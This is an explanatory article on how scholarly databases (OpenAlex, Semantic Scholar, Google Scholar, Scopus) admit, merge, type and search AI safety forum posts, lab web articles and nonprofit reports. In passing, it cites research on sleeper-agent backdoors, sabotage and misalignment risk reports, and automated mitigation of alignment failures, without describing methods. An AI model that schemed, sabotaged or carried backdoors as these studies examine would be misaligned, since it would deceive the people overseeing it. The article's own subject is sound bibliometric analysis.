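# How scholarly databases cover AI safety forum posts, lab articles and nonprofit reports

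## Where AI safety research is published and what a database needs to record it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, through accidents or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. Like most machine learning research, much of it appears in conference proceedings, in journals or as preprints, which are papers that authors post on a server such as arXiv before or without peer review. But researchers also write long posts on internet forums, AI companies publish articles on their own research sites, and nonprofit organisations release reports on their websites. Librarians call research writing published outside journals, books and conference proceedings "grey literature".

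People who want to find or count AI safety research will probably start with a bibliographic database, which catalogues scholarly documents and usually the citations between them. Four are widely used: OpenAlex, a free catalogue run by a nonprofit; Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI; Google Scholar; and Scopus, a subscription product from the publisher Elsevier. Their builders designed them mainly for journal articles, conference papers and preprints, so whether a forum post appears in a search or in a count of last year's AI safety papers depends on rules that weren't written for forum posts.

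### Forums, company sites and nonprofit reports

The Alignment Forum hosts technical research on AI alignment, the part of AI safety that deals with getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. According to the EA Forum's reference entry on the site, it officially launched on October 29, 2018, after a beta version that July, and replaced an older site, the Agent Foundations Forum. Its founders wanted an online hub where established researchers could discuss early-stage ideas and newcomers could get started. Only members can post there directly, but every post also appears on LessWrong, a larger public forum that grew out of a community interested in rationality. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The EA Forum carries more on AI strategy and policy than on experiments.

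Posting on a forum appeals to authors because they can publish a piece the day they finish it, get comments from readers, and correct the text in place. A conference paper takes months to appear, and its format leaves little room for a half-formed argument. However, nobody vouches for a forum post except through comments and votes.

Company researchers have given other reasons for publishing on their own sites. Anthropic's interpretability team started the *Transformer Circuits Thread* in December 2021 to publish research on the internal workings of language models. Some of this work began in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal known for interactive figures. When *Distill* went on hiatus, the team built a website instead because it thought "interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles". Such articles can include diagrams that readers click through, which a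 PDF cannot.

Some of the site's content is much less formal. In the June 2026 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says it will probably never write a paper about some of them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which was inspired by those updates, has a similar stated purpose of sharing research notes and early findings that do not warrant a full publication.

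The blog publishes more substantial research than that description suggests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes experiments in which AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, and compares the results with proposals from 28 human researchers. With its numbered sections, references and long appendices, the article reads like a conference paper. Other entries, such as "Sleeper Agents" from January 2024, point to work that also has an arXiv version. The site on which an article appears is therefore a poor guide to how finished the research is and whether another copy exists.

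Nonprofit reports serve company staff and government officials as well as academics. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A dated report with a short summary suits these readers better than a conference paper published long after the models it describes. Companies also write risk reports about themselves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

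Other researchers cite all of this the way they cite papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability, cites conference papers alongside two Anthropic system cards (the test reports that a company releases with a model) and articles from the websites of Apollo Research and Goodfire, two organisations that study AI models.

### Records, identifiers and works

For a database, these documents differ from papers largely in whether their publishers register them and supply metadata. A record is one entry of metadata (title, authors, date, identifier) that a database receives or extracts. The most useful identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for a document with an agency such as Crossref or DataCite. When publishers register a DOI, they also deposit the document's metadata in a form that software can download in bulk. arXiv registers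 a DOI for each of its preprints, so they reach databases almost as easily as journal articles do, even though preprints also count as grey literature. A web-only article exists only as a web page or PDF on its publisher's site, with no DOI, no deposited metadata and no copy on a preprint server.

Articles from a single research programme can differ in whether they have a DOI. "Zoom In", which Chris Olah and colleagues published in *Distill* in 2020, has one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a *Transformer Circuits* article in the same tradition by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), has only a web address. Olah and Shan Carter co-wrote both. The philosophical paper *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) cites both, and a reader of its reference list would have no reason to think one less of a publication than the other.

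*Open Science as an Opportunity for Academic Grey Literature* (Schöpfel and Prost, 2022) points out that systematic reviews often equate grey literature with unpublished or unreviewed research, whereas library science looks at how documents circulate and how libraries acquire them. The library sense fits AI safety better, since Bowman and colleagues' report, for example, was published and had two sets of reviewers.

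Schöpfel and Prost also show that grey literature can do well inside the scholarly system, since it makes up about a third of HAL, the French national repository. Repositories like this hold theses, conference papers and reports that somebody has deposited and described. But Schöpfel and Prost conclude that deposit is not enough without better metadata, persistent identifiers and long-term archiving, and a web-only article has not even been deposited.

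### Five steps from document to search result

Before users see an online document in a database, the operators admit it, merge its record with any duplicates, assign it a document type, match references to it, and choose whether a default search shows it.

Databases differ most in how they decide what to include. One method is to harvest the metadata that publishers have deposited with Crossref, DataCite and similar agencies, along with the contents of repositories. OpenAlex works largely in this way. Harvesting takes little work, and the metadata are usually clean because someone entered them deliberately. However, it misses anything that nobody registered, such as an Alignment Forum post, which has no publisher to register it.

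Google Scholar finds documents by crawling the web, and Semantic Scholar does so in part. A program follows links, downloads pages and PDFs, and tries to extract a title, authors, a date and a reference list from each. Crawling can reach a document that has no DOI, but the software then has to tell research articles from everything else on the web, which is hard when a forum post has no abstract or formal bibliography. Extraction also introduces errors that a publisher entering the same details in a form would not make.

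Scopus has a committee of experts judge whole publications, such as journals or conference series, against set criteria, and then indexes what the accepted publications issue. This approach gives the most control over quality and leaves the least room for grey literature. A single post cannot get in on its own merit because the committee judges the outlet.

Databases count a document as one work, with all its known copies and versions grouped together, so they need to merge records of the same document. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that a technique for picking out interpretable concepts inside a small language model also worked on one of Anthropic's commercial models. It appeared on the *Transformer Circuits* site on May 21, 2024, and was available only there for two years. In May 2026 Templeton and colleagues put a copy on arXiv, with the 2024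 date still on its front page. If a database has records for both copies and fails to merge them, it counts the work twice, once in each year, and divides its citations between the two records. Even after a correct merge, the database has to choose which year to use, and that choice slightly changes a chart of annual output.

A database needs to record each work's document type because many counts use it as a filter. A search limited to articles and preprints will miss works classed as "report" or "other". Authors' own labels do not settle which type is correct. For example, the citation entry that Lindsey and colleagues supply for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the category "article" and gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal, although the Thread is a company website.

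Reference matching links an item in a paper's reference list to a work in the database. Software looks for a DOI or an arXiv number in the item and, if it finds neither, compares the title, authors and year with those of works already in the database. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* lists the *Distill* article with a DOI, so that item should match at once. It lists Lindsey and colleagues' article with a web address. It also cites a 2024 Alignment Forum post, "The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong". If the database has no record of that post, the software can't link the citation, and it isn't counted for any work.

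Last, the operators choose what a default search shows. OpenAlex, for example, has a core corpus that every search covers and an expansion corpus that users must choose to include. The coverage rate, the share of documents of one kind that a database holds, can therefore overstate what a default search finds. A database could hold 80 of 100 forum posts, a coverage rate of 80 percent, and a user who never changed the settings could still see none of them.

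### Three sample documents

Three documents, one from each group of outlets, give these rules something definite to act on.

Alex Turner's forum post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives a numerical reward for good behaviour. Turner argues that reward mostly strengthens whatever computations led up to it, so a robot repeatedly rewarded for putting away trash is more likely to end up caring about trash than about the reward signal. Researchers often assume instead that a system trained this way will come to want reward for its own sake. The post has been influential on the forums, and later posts still linked to it in December 2025.

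The post is hard to catalogue. The forum lists Turner under his username, TurnTrout. The post has no abstract, and it cites sources in hyperlinks and footnotes, with no reference list. Turner has also changed the text since publication. In November 2022 he withdrew a general claim about how reward reinforces earlier computations, and in September 2023 he added a note limiting the post to one family of training algorithms. There are copies on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong, a mirror site and Turner's own website, where one of the central sentences ends differently. A web search by title finds neither a DOI nor an arXiv copy.

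The company article is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Lindsey and 26 colleagues published on March 27, 2025. They traced the intermediate steps by which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates an internal representation of Texas and then arrives at Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Readers can explore the underlying graphs on the article's web page, which is much of the reason for publishing it there. Its citation entry gives a web address but no DOI, and arXiv searches turn up no copy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been an equally good example before a copy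 of it appeared on arXiv. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Lindsey article by its web address, so there is at least one citation to it that a database could record.

The nonprofit report is METR's "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", dated October 20, 2026. It has no known DOI or arXiv copy. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, discusses the review, so part of the response to it is also grey literature.

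METR's earlier work suggests that a database would have to handle reviews published in several files and versions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, publishing an executive summary on a web page and the full text in two PDFs. METR wrote the second PDF after Anthropic sent it a revised report on March 3, and added an appendix on the differences. A registry would normally hold the publisher's statement of how two such files relate, but for a web-only article, database operators have to work that out from the page.

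## OpenAlex: records harvested from registries and repositories

OpenAlex grew out of Microsoft Academic Graph, a free catalogue of research that Microsoft launched in 2015. In May 2021 Microsoft announced that it would retire the service on December 31. OurResearch, a nonprofit that works for open scholarship, took over the last full dataset except the patents, according to *Comparison of metadata with relevance for bibliometrics* (2022). In *OpenAlex*, Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) counted about 209 million works in the new catalogue, roughly half of them with a DOI. By October 2026 a default search covered 328.8 million works, according to OpenAlex's *Works Overview*.

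OpenAlex includes many works that lack a DOI, but nearly all of its sources are places where somebody has already registered or deposited the document. A forum post or company article that nobody has registered or deposited is therefore unlikely to appear in it.

### How a record becomes a work

*How it's built* lists Crossref and DataCite first among OpenAlex's sources. The list also includes PubMed (the main index of biomedical research), the Directory of Open Access Journals, the Internet Archive, large repositories such as arXiv, HAL and Zenodo, and thousands of university repositories. OpenAlex extracts further metadata from more than 50 million open access PDFs and from journal web pages, and some publishers send it their metadata directly.

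OpenAlex continuously copies new records from the DOI registries, so a publisher that registers DOIs doesn't need to do anything else to have its work included. The *Distill* article "Zoom In" entered OpenAlex this way.

Repositories use a different mechanism, a protocol called OAI-PMH. A repository that supports it lists its records in a standard format at a fixed web address, called an endpoint, where software can collect them. According to OpenAlex's *Repositories*, OpenAlex tracks about 7,000 repositories and queries about 5,000 endpoints every day. The first harvest copies the whole back catalogue. Later harvests request only records that have changed since the last successful one, with a day's overlap to avoid gaps. The harvester will therefore miss an old report if the repository adds it later and gives the new record an old date stamp.

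OpenAlex then checks whether each record describes a document already in its database. A shared DOI, PubMed number or arXiv number counts as a match. Without one, software compares titles and authors, so a repository record needs at least a title and the first author's name. When a record matches, OpenAlex adds it to the existing work as a "location", meaning one copy of the document in one place. A paper with an arXiv preprint, a published conference version and a copy in a university repository should appear as one work with three locations. About 140 million works, or roughly 44 percent, have at least one location in a repository.

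The matching can also produce two works for one document. Some repositories assign their own DOI to an already published paper. If the repository's record omits the publisher's DOI, OpenAlex treats the copy as a different paper.

OpenAlex creates a new work for any record that matches no existing one, unless the record has neither an identifier nor a usable title. Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" has a usable title, so OpenAlex would not drop a record of it if one arrived.

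### Why a web-only article has no regular way in

OpenAlex's *Getting indexed* describes two ways to have work included. A journal can register DOIs for its articles, or a repository manager can send OpenAlex the repository's endpoint and ask to be added to the harvesting list. Neither option suits someone who publishes an article only on the web.

By July 2026, OpenAlex had parsed the metadata in roughly 300 million "landing pages", which describe a document and link to its full text. OpenAlex defines a landing page as the address behind a publisher's DOI or the record page in a repository. It visits these pages to fill in details of documents it already has records for.

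A web-only article could still turn up in OpenAlex, but its author has no dependable way of getting it there. An OpenAlex help page written when the catalogue held 240 million works said that a record could consist of publicly available information on the internet. OpenAlex's *Overview*, an August 2026 version of the same page, kept that wording and added that records from noisier sources had to meet a higher bar before they became works. The October version mentions neither point. OpenAlex also doesn't explain which records it takes from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages as well as books and papers.

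OpenAlex does include grey literature. According to its *2024 in Review*, it made HAL, the French repository, a primary source of new works that year. A thesis or technical report in HAL has a good chance of becoming a work in OpenAlex, but a report on a company's own website does not, even if it is more polished and widely read.

### Records inherited from Microsoft Academic Graph

Microsoft, by contrast, built its catalogue mostly by scraping web pages, so in principle a document could get in without having a DOI or being in a repository. OpenAlex describes the project as an attempt to catalogue all the scholarly literature on the internet.

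The resulting coverage was very broad. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020) reviews earlier comparisons of databases, including one that matched the entire collections of five databases. Microsoft Academic, the search service built on the same data, had the largest coverage of the five and held 81 percent of the documents in Scopus, though some of its documents were not scientific. Another comparison, based on publications in the University of Zurich's repository, found that Microsoft Academic covered documents other than journal articles better than the two large subscription indexes, Scopus and Web of Science.

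OpenAlex inherited all of this except the patents. Tay (2022), in *What can you actually find in a open citation index like OpenAlex*, found over 5 million books there, 3.6 million of them without a DOI. In a sample of these, most had an identifier from Microsoft's catalogue. The inherited records had gaps, though. Tay searched for fewer than ten classic social science texts and found many missing.

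OpenAlex gives a similar warning about repositories. Some records from before 2022 list a university repository as a document's only location, but Microsoft created those records unsystematically, so they do not fully cover any repository.

The same caution applies to AI safety writing from before 2022. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, so Microsoft's software could have picked up posts for about three years. If OpenAlex has a record for one post from 2019, that is no evidence that it has the others, and a researcher who tested coverage with a few well-known posts could easily be misled.

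Tay expected OpenAlex's advantage in books to shrink over time because OpenAlex does not have Microsoft's crawlers. Coverage of forum posts and company articles should fall for the same reason, since they depended on crawling even more than books did. No published study appears to have measured whether this has happened. *Comparison of metadata with relevance for bibliometrics* compares OpenAlex with Microsoft's catalogue only up to 2020, before the handover, so it covers what OpenAlex took over but not what it has missed since.

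The size of any fall in coverage depends on how many posts Microsoft had picked up. If its software rarely classified forum posts as scholarly, coverage was already near zero in 2021 and could not have fallen much. Researchers could test this directly by drawing random samples of Alignment Forum posts from 2019 to 2021 and from 2022 to 2024, looking up every title in OpenAlex, and comparing the two coverage rates.

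### The core and expansion corpora

On November 4, 2025, OpenAlex replaced the software behind its catalogue with a new version codenamed Walden. The new version added about 190 million works, which OpenAlex (2025) described as datasets, software and other research objects. According to OpenAlex's *xpac*, they came from thousands of institutional and subject repositories and from DataCite, whose records OpenAlex now took in full.

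Priem (2026) explained in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* that OpenAlex used to take most metadata from Crossref and other publisher sources and add repository records on top, but has created works directly from repository metadata since Walden. This matters for reports and theses, which often exist only in a repository and so have no publisher record to attach to.

Most users do not see the new works unless they ask for them. OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* divides the catalogue into a core of more than 320 million works and an expansion of about 190 million. Users of OpenAlex's programming interface can search both by adding "corpus=all" to the request. Older instructions use the setting "include_xpac", which still works.

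OpenAlex gives two reasons for this arrangement. First, many expansion records contain little more than a title and an identifier, so their metadata are noisier on average. Second, a sudden jump in result counts would have broken many saved queries and dashboards. OpenAlex advises people doing careful bibliometrics to use only the core, and people who want the widest coverage to search everything. Someone measuring how much AI safety grey literature OpenAlex holds falls into the second group, even if they are doing careful bibliometrics.

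Where an unmatched repository record ended up depends on when OpenAlex processed it. Records that matched no existing work at the November 2025 cutover went into the expansion. Since then, OpenAlex has put newly created works of this kind into the core. (The same help page also states that theses, reports and other unmatched records are not in the core count, but that passage seems to describe the older records.)

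Suppose a nonprofit deposited one report in a university repository in September 2025 and a similar one in December 2025. Unless the first matched a work that OpenAlex already held, it probably went into the expansion, while the second went into the core, so a default search would find only the second. When OpenAlex adds a repository it has never harvested, though, it copies the whole back catalogue and puts any unmatched records in the core, however old they are. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports about 500 new endpoints from OpenAIRE, a European open science network, so this has happened on some scale. These arbitrary differences can distort a chart of output over time.

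Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, independently measured the change by comparing a snapshot of the catalogue from September 2025 with one from February 2026. For publication years 2018 to 2024, and with the expansion included, journal records rose by 1.25 percent, while repository records rose by 540 percent, from 7.1 million to 45.4 million. Journals' share of the records fell from 61 percent to 35 percent. Another 6.4 million records came from catalogues of physical samples, such as rocks.

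The 540 percent figure measures growth in works with DOIs, many of them datasets. Haupka's published code counts distinct DOIs, so the totals leave out any work without one. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAlex now covers much more informal writing.

Haupka also found differences in reference counts and in how OpenAlex classifies open access, and advises anyone who analyses OpenAlex to report which snapshot they used. Anyone counting AI safety grey literature should also report whether the count covers the core alone or both corpora.

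### Document types and the July 2026 classifier

Until July 2026, OpenAlex mostly took a work's document type from the source that supplied the record. Crossref, DataCite and repositories each have their own labels, which depositors choose from a menu without anyone checking, and some sources supply none. As a result, many works listed as "article" were something else.

The problem affected even well-described publications. *Investigating Document Type Discrepancies Between OpenAlex and the Web of Science* found that over 4 percent of the publications held by both databases appeared to be misclassified as research articles or reviews. The error rate across the whole catalogue was much higher.

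In July 2026 OpenAlex introduced a new classifier for work types, which Mantena (2026) described in *An Overhaul of Type Classification*. The team defined 25 types, then wrote about 160 rules, ordered from most to least reliable. The software tries the rules in turn on each work's record and applies the first one that fits. One rule catches correction notices whose titles begin with "Erratum to:". Others match the words that repositories in different countries use for a dissertation. If no rule fits, the software labels the work an "article". The first run changed the type of 49.6 million works, about a tenth of the catalogue.

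To measure accuracy, the team had three language models from different families label 1,000 works without seeing the old or new types, and counted the majority label as correct. The old types were right for 69.3 percent of the works and the new ones for 78.1 percent. Of the sampled works whose type had changed, 43 went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong.

That is good evidence of an overall improvement, but weaker evidence about reports. The three models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but models can make the same mistakes about what counts as a report. A sample drawn from across the catalogue also contains mostly journal articles, and Mantena notes that Crossref records give the classifier much more information than repository records do. About a quarter of all works arrive with no type label from their source. Where the previous label was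 more specific than "article", falling back on the default can make the type worse. The team accepted this drawback in order to have rules that anyone can inspect.

OpenAlex's *Work types* defines all 25 types, including one for company and institutional reports but none for blog or forum posts. The table shows the types AI safety writing would most likely receive.

| Type | Meaning in OpenAlex | AI safety writing that could fit |
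|---|---|---|
| article | Original research, usually in a journal; also the default when no rule applies | Any document whose record gives no clue to its form |
| preprint | A paper whose main copy is on a preprint server | Templeton and colleagues' article, since May 2026 |
| report | A technical report or working paper from an institution, agency or company | System cards and nonprofit reports, once somebody registers or deposits them |
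| peer-review | An assessment of one other work | METR's reviews of company risk reports |
| editorial | The views of a person or organisation on a broad topic | A forum post that argues a position |
| other | A catch-all that includes news items | Announcements and short updates |

Because of this default, a filter for "report" will miss any report that arrived without a usable label, and a filter for "article" will pick up some of those reports. Checking where each work's main copy is hosted, as well as its type, is a better way to separate AI safety's journal papers from its grey literature. Users can also report individual errors, and an approved correction overrides the type that the rules assigned.

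### Missing topics, affiliations and sources

A search can miss a work that is in the core and has the right type if other fields are empty. OpenAlex assigns topics by running a classifier over each work's title and abstract, and a researcher might use those topics to collect papers on AI safety. In *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, a February 2026 message to other OpenAlex users, Augustyn (2026) reported that about 27 percent of documents in the newest snapshot had no topics. Many were datasets and letters, which are hard to classify, but over 32 million were articles. Another user, Christos Petrou, replied that the gap began with works from October 2025, peaked in November, when he thought more than 80 percent lacked topics, and had closed by January. Because of this gap, a topic search in that snapshot would have shown a sharp fall in late 2025 regardless of how much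 people published.

The classifier would have trouble linking a forum post or web article to AI safety even if OpenAlex held a record of it. Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" has no abstract, so the classifier would have only the title, which contains no word that someone outside the field would associate with AI safety.

Affiliations are also incomplete. OpenAlex links the institution names that authors give to a standard list of organisations, so a user can search for everything published by, say, Anthropic's staff. After Walden, users reported that fewer works had this information. SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* found records that listed authors without any affiliation, and attributed part of the decline to technical problems in the transition. Missing affiliations were especially noticeable in papers from Elsevier, the largest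 publisher. Counting a company's output this way is especially risky, because a lab's papers can lose their affiliations and its web-only articles were never in the catalogue.

Priem describes a third fault, in the field that records where a work is hosted. OpenAlex could not tell which repository about 20.6 million of its harvested works came from, and it had attributed others to the wrong one. The correction in February 2026 gave those works a source and moved 8.9 million works from one open access category to another. Until then, a search restricted to a particular repository could have missed documents that OpenAlex had collected from it.

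OpenAlex repairs such faults quickly, and according to its town hall report some fixes that used to take two weeks now take a day. But because the data changes so quickly, the same query can return quite different results a month later.

### What the rules imply for the three sample documents

Turner's post can't enter OpenAlex by either of the regular routes. The Microsoft exception doesn't apply, because Microsoft retired its catalogue at the end of 2021 and Turner published the post in 2022. OpenAlex should therefore have no work for it in the core or the expansion. This prediction is based on OpenAlex's published rules, and a search for the title with "corpus=all" would test it. A default search doesn't cover the expansion.

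OpenAlex would not exclude Turner's post for its format alone. Tay's and Haupka's analyses of OpenAlex are blog posts, but they have DOIs, so OpenAlex can harvest their records as it does those of journal articles. If Turner's post had a DOI, its type would be hard to predict. It comes close to the definition of an editorial because it argues against a widespread assumption, and to that of an article because it offers original ideas that other researchers cite. OpenAlex would most likely label it an "article" by default, since its rules would have little metadata to work with.

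*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is probably missing for the same reasons as Turner's post. Its journal-style citation entry is only text for readers to copy into their reference lists and does not register the document anywhere.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* should now be in the core with the type "preprint", because OpenAlex harvests arXiv directly. Its year is less certain, because the arXiv record dates from 2026 but Templeton and colleagues still ask readers of that copy to cite the 2024 web version.

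METR's review of Anthropic's risk report should, like Turner's post, be absent from both corpora. If METR registered it, OpenAlex could label it either "report" or "peer-review". It seems to fit "report" because it comes from an institution and appeared outside the journal system. But it also assesses a single other document, as OpenAlex's definition of "peer-review" requires, and its title begins with "Review of". The type would depend on what METR entered in the registration form and on which of the 160 rules applied first.

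## Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar: indexes built by crawling

OpenAlex has no regular way to pick up a document that nobody has registered or deposited. Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar could, because both crawl the web. Semantic Scholar's crawler collects PDFs that look like academic papers, while Google Scholar also accepts ordinary web pages if its software can find a title, an author and a date on them. An article that exists only as a web page therefore has some chance of appearing in Google Scholar but very little chance of appearing in Semantic Scholar.

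### Where Semantic Scholar gets its papers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched Semantic Scholar in 2015. It draws on more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers that have agreements with Ai2, and Ai2's own crawler, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023). In January 2023 the catalogue held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citations.

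A typical source supplies a paper's title, authors, venue and date, and often a link to a PDF. According to a July 2023 version of Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most papers come from partners. Semantic Scholar therefore depends mainly on metadata that others prepare, much as OpenAlex does, supplemented by its crawler. Kinney and colleagues do not report how many papers came from the crawler alone.

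Semantic Scholar's partner page, *Publishers*, lists arXiv, HAL, PubMed, SSRN (a preprint server used mostly by social scientists), the computer science index DBLP and most of the large journal publishers, but no forums. Microsoft is the only large AI developer listed, probably because it ran an academic catalogue until 2021.

A little of the information also comes from people. Authors can claim and correct the page that lists their papers, and Ai2 staff fix errors that users report by email.

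### How the software reads a PDF

A PDF stores instructions for where each character goes on the page, but doesn't reliably mark which text is a title and which is a footnote. Kinney and colleagues describe three steps for recovering that structure. First, software extracts plain text from the PDF, working out where words begin and end and in what order to read them. Next, the software makes an image of each page, and an object detection model draws boxes around the figures, tables and paragraphs. A second model then labels pieces of the text as title, author, section heading, body text or bibliography.

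Other software combines these labels and splits each bibliography entry into its parts, and Semantic Scholar builds much of its citation data from the result. Kinney and colleagues call the whole process difficult and error-prone. The labelling model was designed for scientific PDFs, so it will probably do worse on a nonprofit report with a cover page, an executive summary and sources in footnotes.

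Semantic Scholar then decides which records describe the same paper. It groups records with similar titles, and a trained model compares each pair within a group on title, abstract, author names and venue. Ai2 trained the model on pairs of records from different sources. Pairs that shared a DOI or a PDF were examples of a match, and pairs with similar titles but different DOIs or PDFs were examples of separate papers. This helps when an article's title changes slightly between versions. It helps less when a document's records have no abstract or venue, because the model then has little to compare beyond the title and authors.

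The catalogue also uses a classifier to assign papers to fields such as medicine or computer science. In January 2023 about 60 million of its 205 million papers had no field because their records contained too little information. That was nearly twice as many as in medicine, the largest named field. Ai2 trained the classifier by labelling publication venues by hand and giving every paper the label of its venue. Like OpenAlex's topic classifier, it works from the title and abstract, so a document without an abstract could end up with no field, and a search filtered to computer science would miss it.

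### Pages that exist only as HTML

Forum posts and the articles on the *Transformer Circuits* site are published in HTML, the format of ordinary web pages. Kinney and colleagues describe no step for parsing HTML. Temso, whose software identifies crawlers from their traffic, says Ai2's crawler searches academic domains for PDFs, so it would not collect forum posts.

An HTML article can still get a record if a source sends its metadata. The *Distill* web article "Zoom In" has a DOI registered with Crossref, so Semantic Scholar should receive its title, authors and date. Some records in the catalogue contain only such metadata, with no link to a copy. These records can collect citations, but without a PDF the software can't extract the article's own references. The publisher has to supply them, and not all publishers do.

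Authors can also ask Semantic Scholar to add a paper. They claim their author page, paste a link to a public PDF, and wait about two weeks. The *Frequently Asked Questions* rule out papers without a public PDF, papers behind a login, and anything "non-academic", a term they don't define. They also list reasons why the automated system may reject a PDF that meets those conditions:

- The PDF does not have the format of an academic paper.
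- The website blocks crawlers, or relies on JavaScript (code that builds the page in the reader's browser), which can make the PDF hard to find.
- The host is not an approved source, and the paper did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals.

A forum author could get past the first two obstacles by typesetting the post as a paper and putting it on a simple web page. The last obstacle is harder, because a personal website or company blog is unlikely to be an approved source. But the same document says that Semantic Scholar creates an author page whenever it discovers a public publication on the internet, which suggests that the crawler sometimes collects PDFs from unapproved sources. The rules are therefore a much better guide to whether Semantic Scholar will index an HTML page than to whether it will index a PDF report. They date from 2023, and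 Ai2 may have changed them since.

### Research assistants that use the same papers

A gap in Semantic Scholar also affects tools that search its papers for users. Ai2's own research assistant, Asta, retrieves papers relevant to a question, and a language model then writes a report citing them. *Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) gives a count of the papers Asta cites most often. In response to 113,292 questions over about seven months, Asta cited 2.07 million papers a total of 4.95 million times. The count covers only papers in Semantic Scholar's database.

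AI researchers, the people most likely to need a forum post or a company article, were the largest group of users, but the tool probably could not retrieve either. Users are unlikely to notice the gap from the reports. If a user asks Asta what researchers have said about whether AI systems come to want reward, it can write a fluent, well-referenced answer from conference papers and preprints, and the user will not learn from it that Turner's post exists.

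Papers with a record are not all equally visible either. Atmakuri and colleagues report that 85 percent of Asta's citations go to papers whose full text it can search, so an article for which Semantic Scholar has only metadata seems to be at a disadvantage.

Atmakuri and colleagues name Elicit, SciSpace, FutureHouse's tools and OpenAI's Deep Research as assistants that work in a similar way, but they may not search the same papers. On its help pages, Elicit describes its coverage by type of source, including professional societies, open access publishers, preprint servers, institutional repositories and government agencies. A forum or a company's research site fits none of those types. Deep Research searches the open web, so it can find a forum post even if no scholarly database covers it.

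Other developers can build on Semantic Scholar as well, because Ai2 gives away its data. By early 2023 it had issued more than 700 access keys to students, nonprofits and companies, and its servers handled nearly 150 million requests in December 2022. Ai2 does not publish a list of the tools built on its data, but users can check whether an assistant covers grey literature by asking it for a few known posts by title.

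### What Google Scholar accepts

Google Scholar can include an article without a DOI, a deposited record or an agreement with the publisher. Under Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, a site's content must consist primarily of scholarly articles, which Google defines as journal and conference papers, technical reports, dissertations, preprints, drafts and abstracts. Readers who click through from a search must also be able to see the full text or the complete abstract without logging in or dismissing a pop-up.

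Google lists news and magazine articles, book reviews and editorials as unsuitable. Nonprofit reports seem to qualify as technical reports. Forum posts are harder to place because they range from experiments to opinion pieces and job announcements. The first condition applies to a site as a whole, so even an excellent technical post could be left out because of the other posts on its site. The Alignment Forum, where most posts are technical, comes closer to meeting this condition than LessWrong or the EA Forum, which cover many other subjects.

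Google's software also has to reach the article. Google recommends that every article be reachable from the home page through at most ten plain links, and it warns that JavaScript navigation makes articles hard to find. A forum that shows older posts only when a reader clicks a button would also need a plain list of posts by date. Every article needs its own address, and no file can exceed five megabytes.

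Google suggests an easier method for individual authors, which is to upload a PDF to their own website and link to it from a list of publications. The title should be in large type at the top of the first page, with the authors' names on the line below, and the paper should end with a section headed "References" or "Bibliography". Google expects its crawler to find such a paper within several weeks. A researcher who turned a forum post into such a PDF would have a fair chance of getting it into Google Scholar, but OpenAlex would probably never find it, and Semantic Scholar might reject it because of where it was hosted.

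### The tags that identify an article

Once Google has a page, its software needs to work out who wrote it and when. It does this most reliably when the website states both in meta tags, which are lines of code that readers do not see. The tags must give at least the title, the first author's full name and the year. If any of the three is missing, Google treats the page as if it had no tags. The table gives the tags most relevant to AI safety writing.

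| Tag | What Google wants in it | What a forum or nonprofit could supply |
|---|---|---|
| citation_title | The title of the article, without the name of the site | The post's title, without "LessWrong" or "EA Forum" |
| citation_author | One author per tag, with no affiliations | The author's display name, which may be a username |
| citation_publication_date | The date that other papers would cite | The date of first posting, even if the author later edited the text |
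| citation_technical_report_institution | The institution that issued a report | METR, for one of its reports |
| citation_pdf_url | The address of the PDF that holds the full text | A report's PDF, if the website has one |

Without tags, the software infers the title and authors from the layout. It takes the largest text at the top of the page as the title and looks for the authors' names just before or after it, in slightly smaller type. Google warns that this will sometimes go wrong and that errors can keep an article out of the index. If the site's name is in larger type than the article's title, for example, the software may record the site's name as the title. Comments below a forum post can cause further errors because they carry other people's names and dates.

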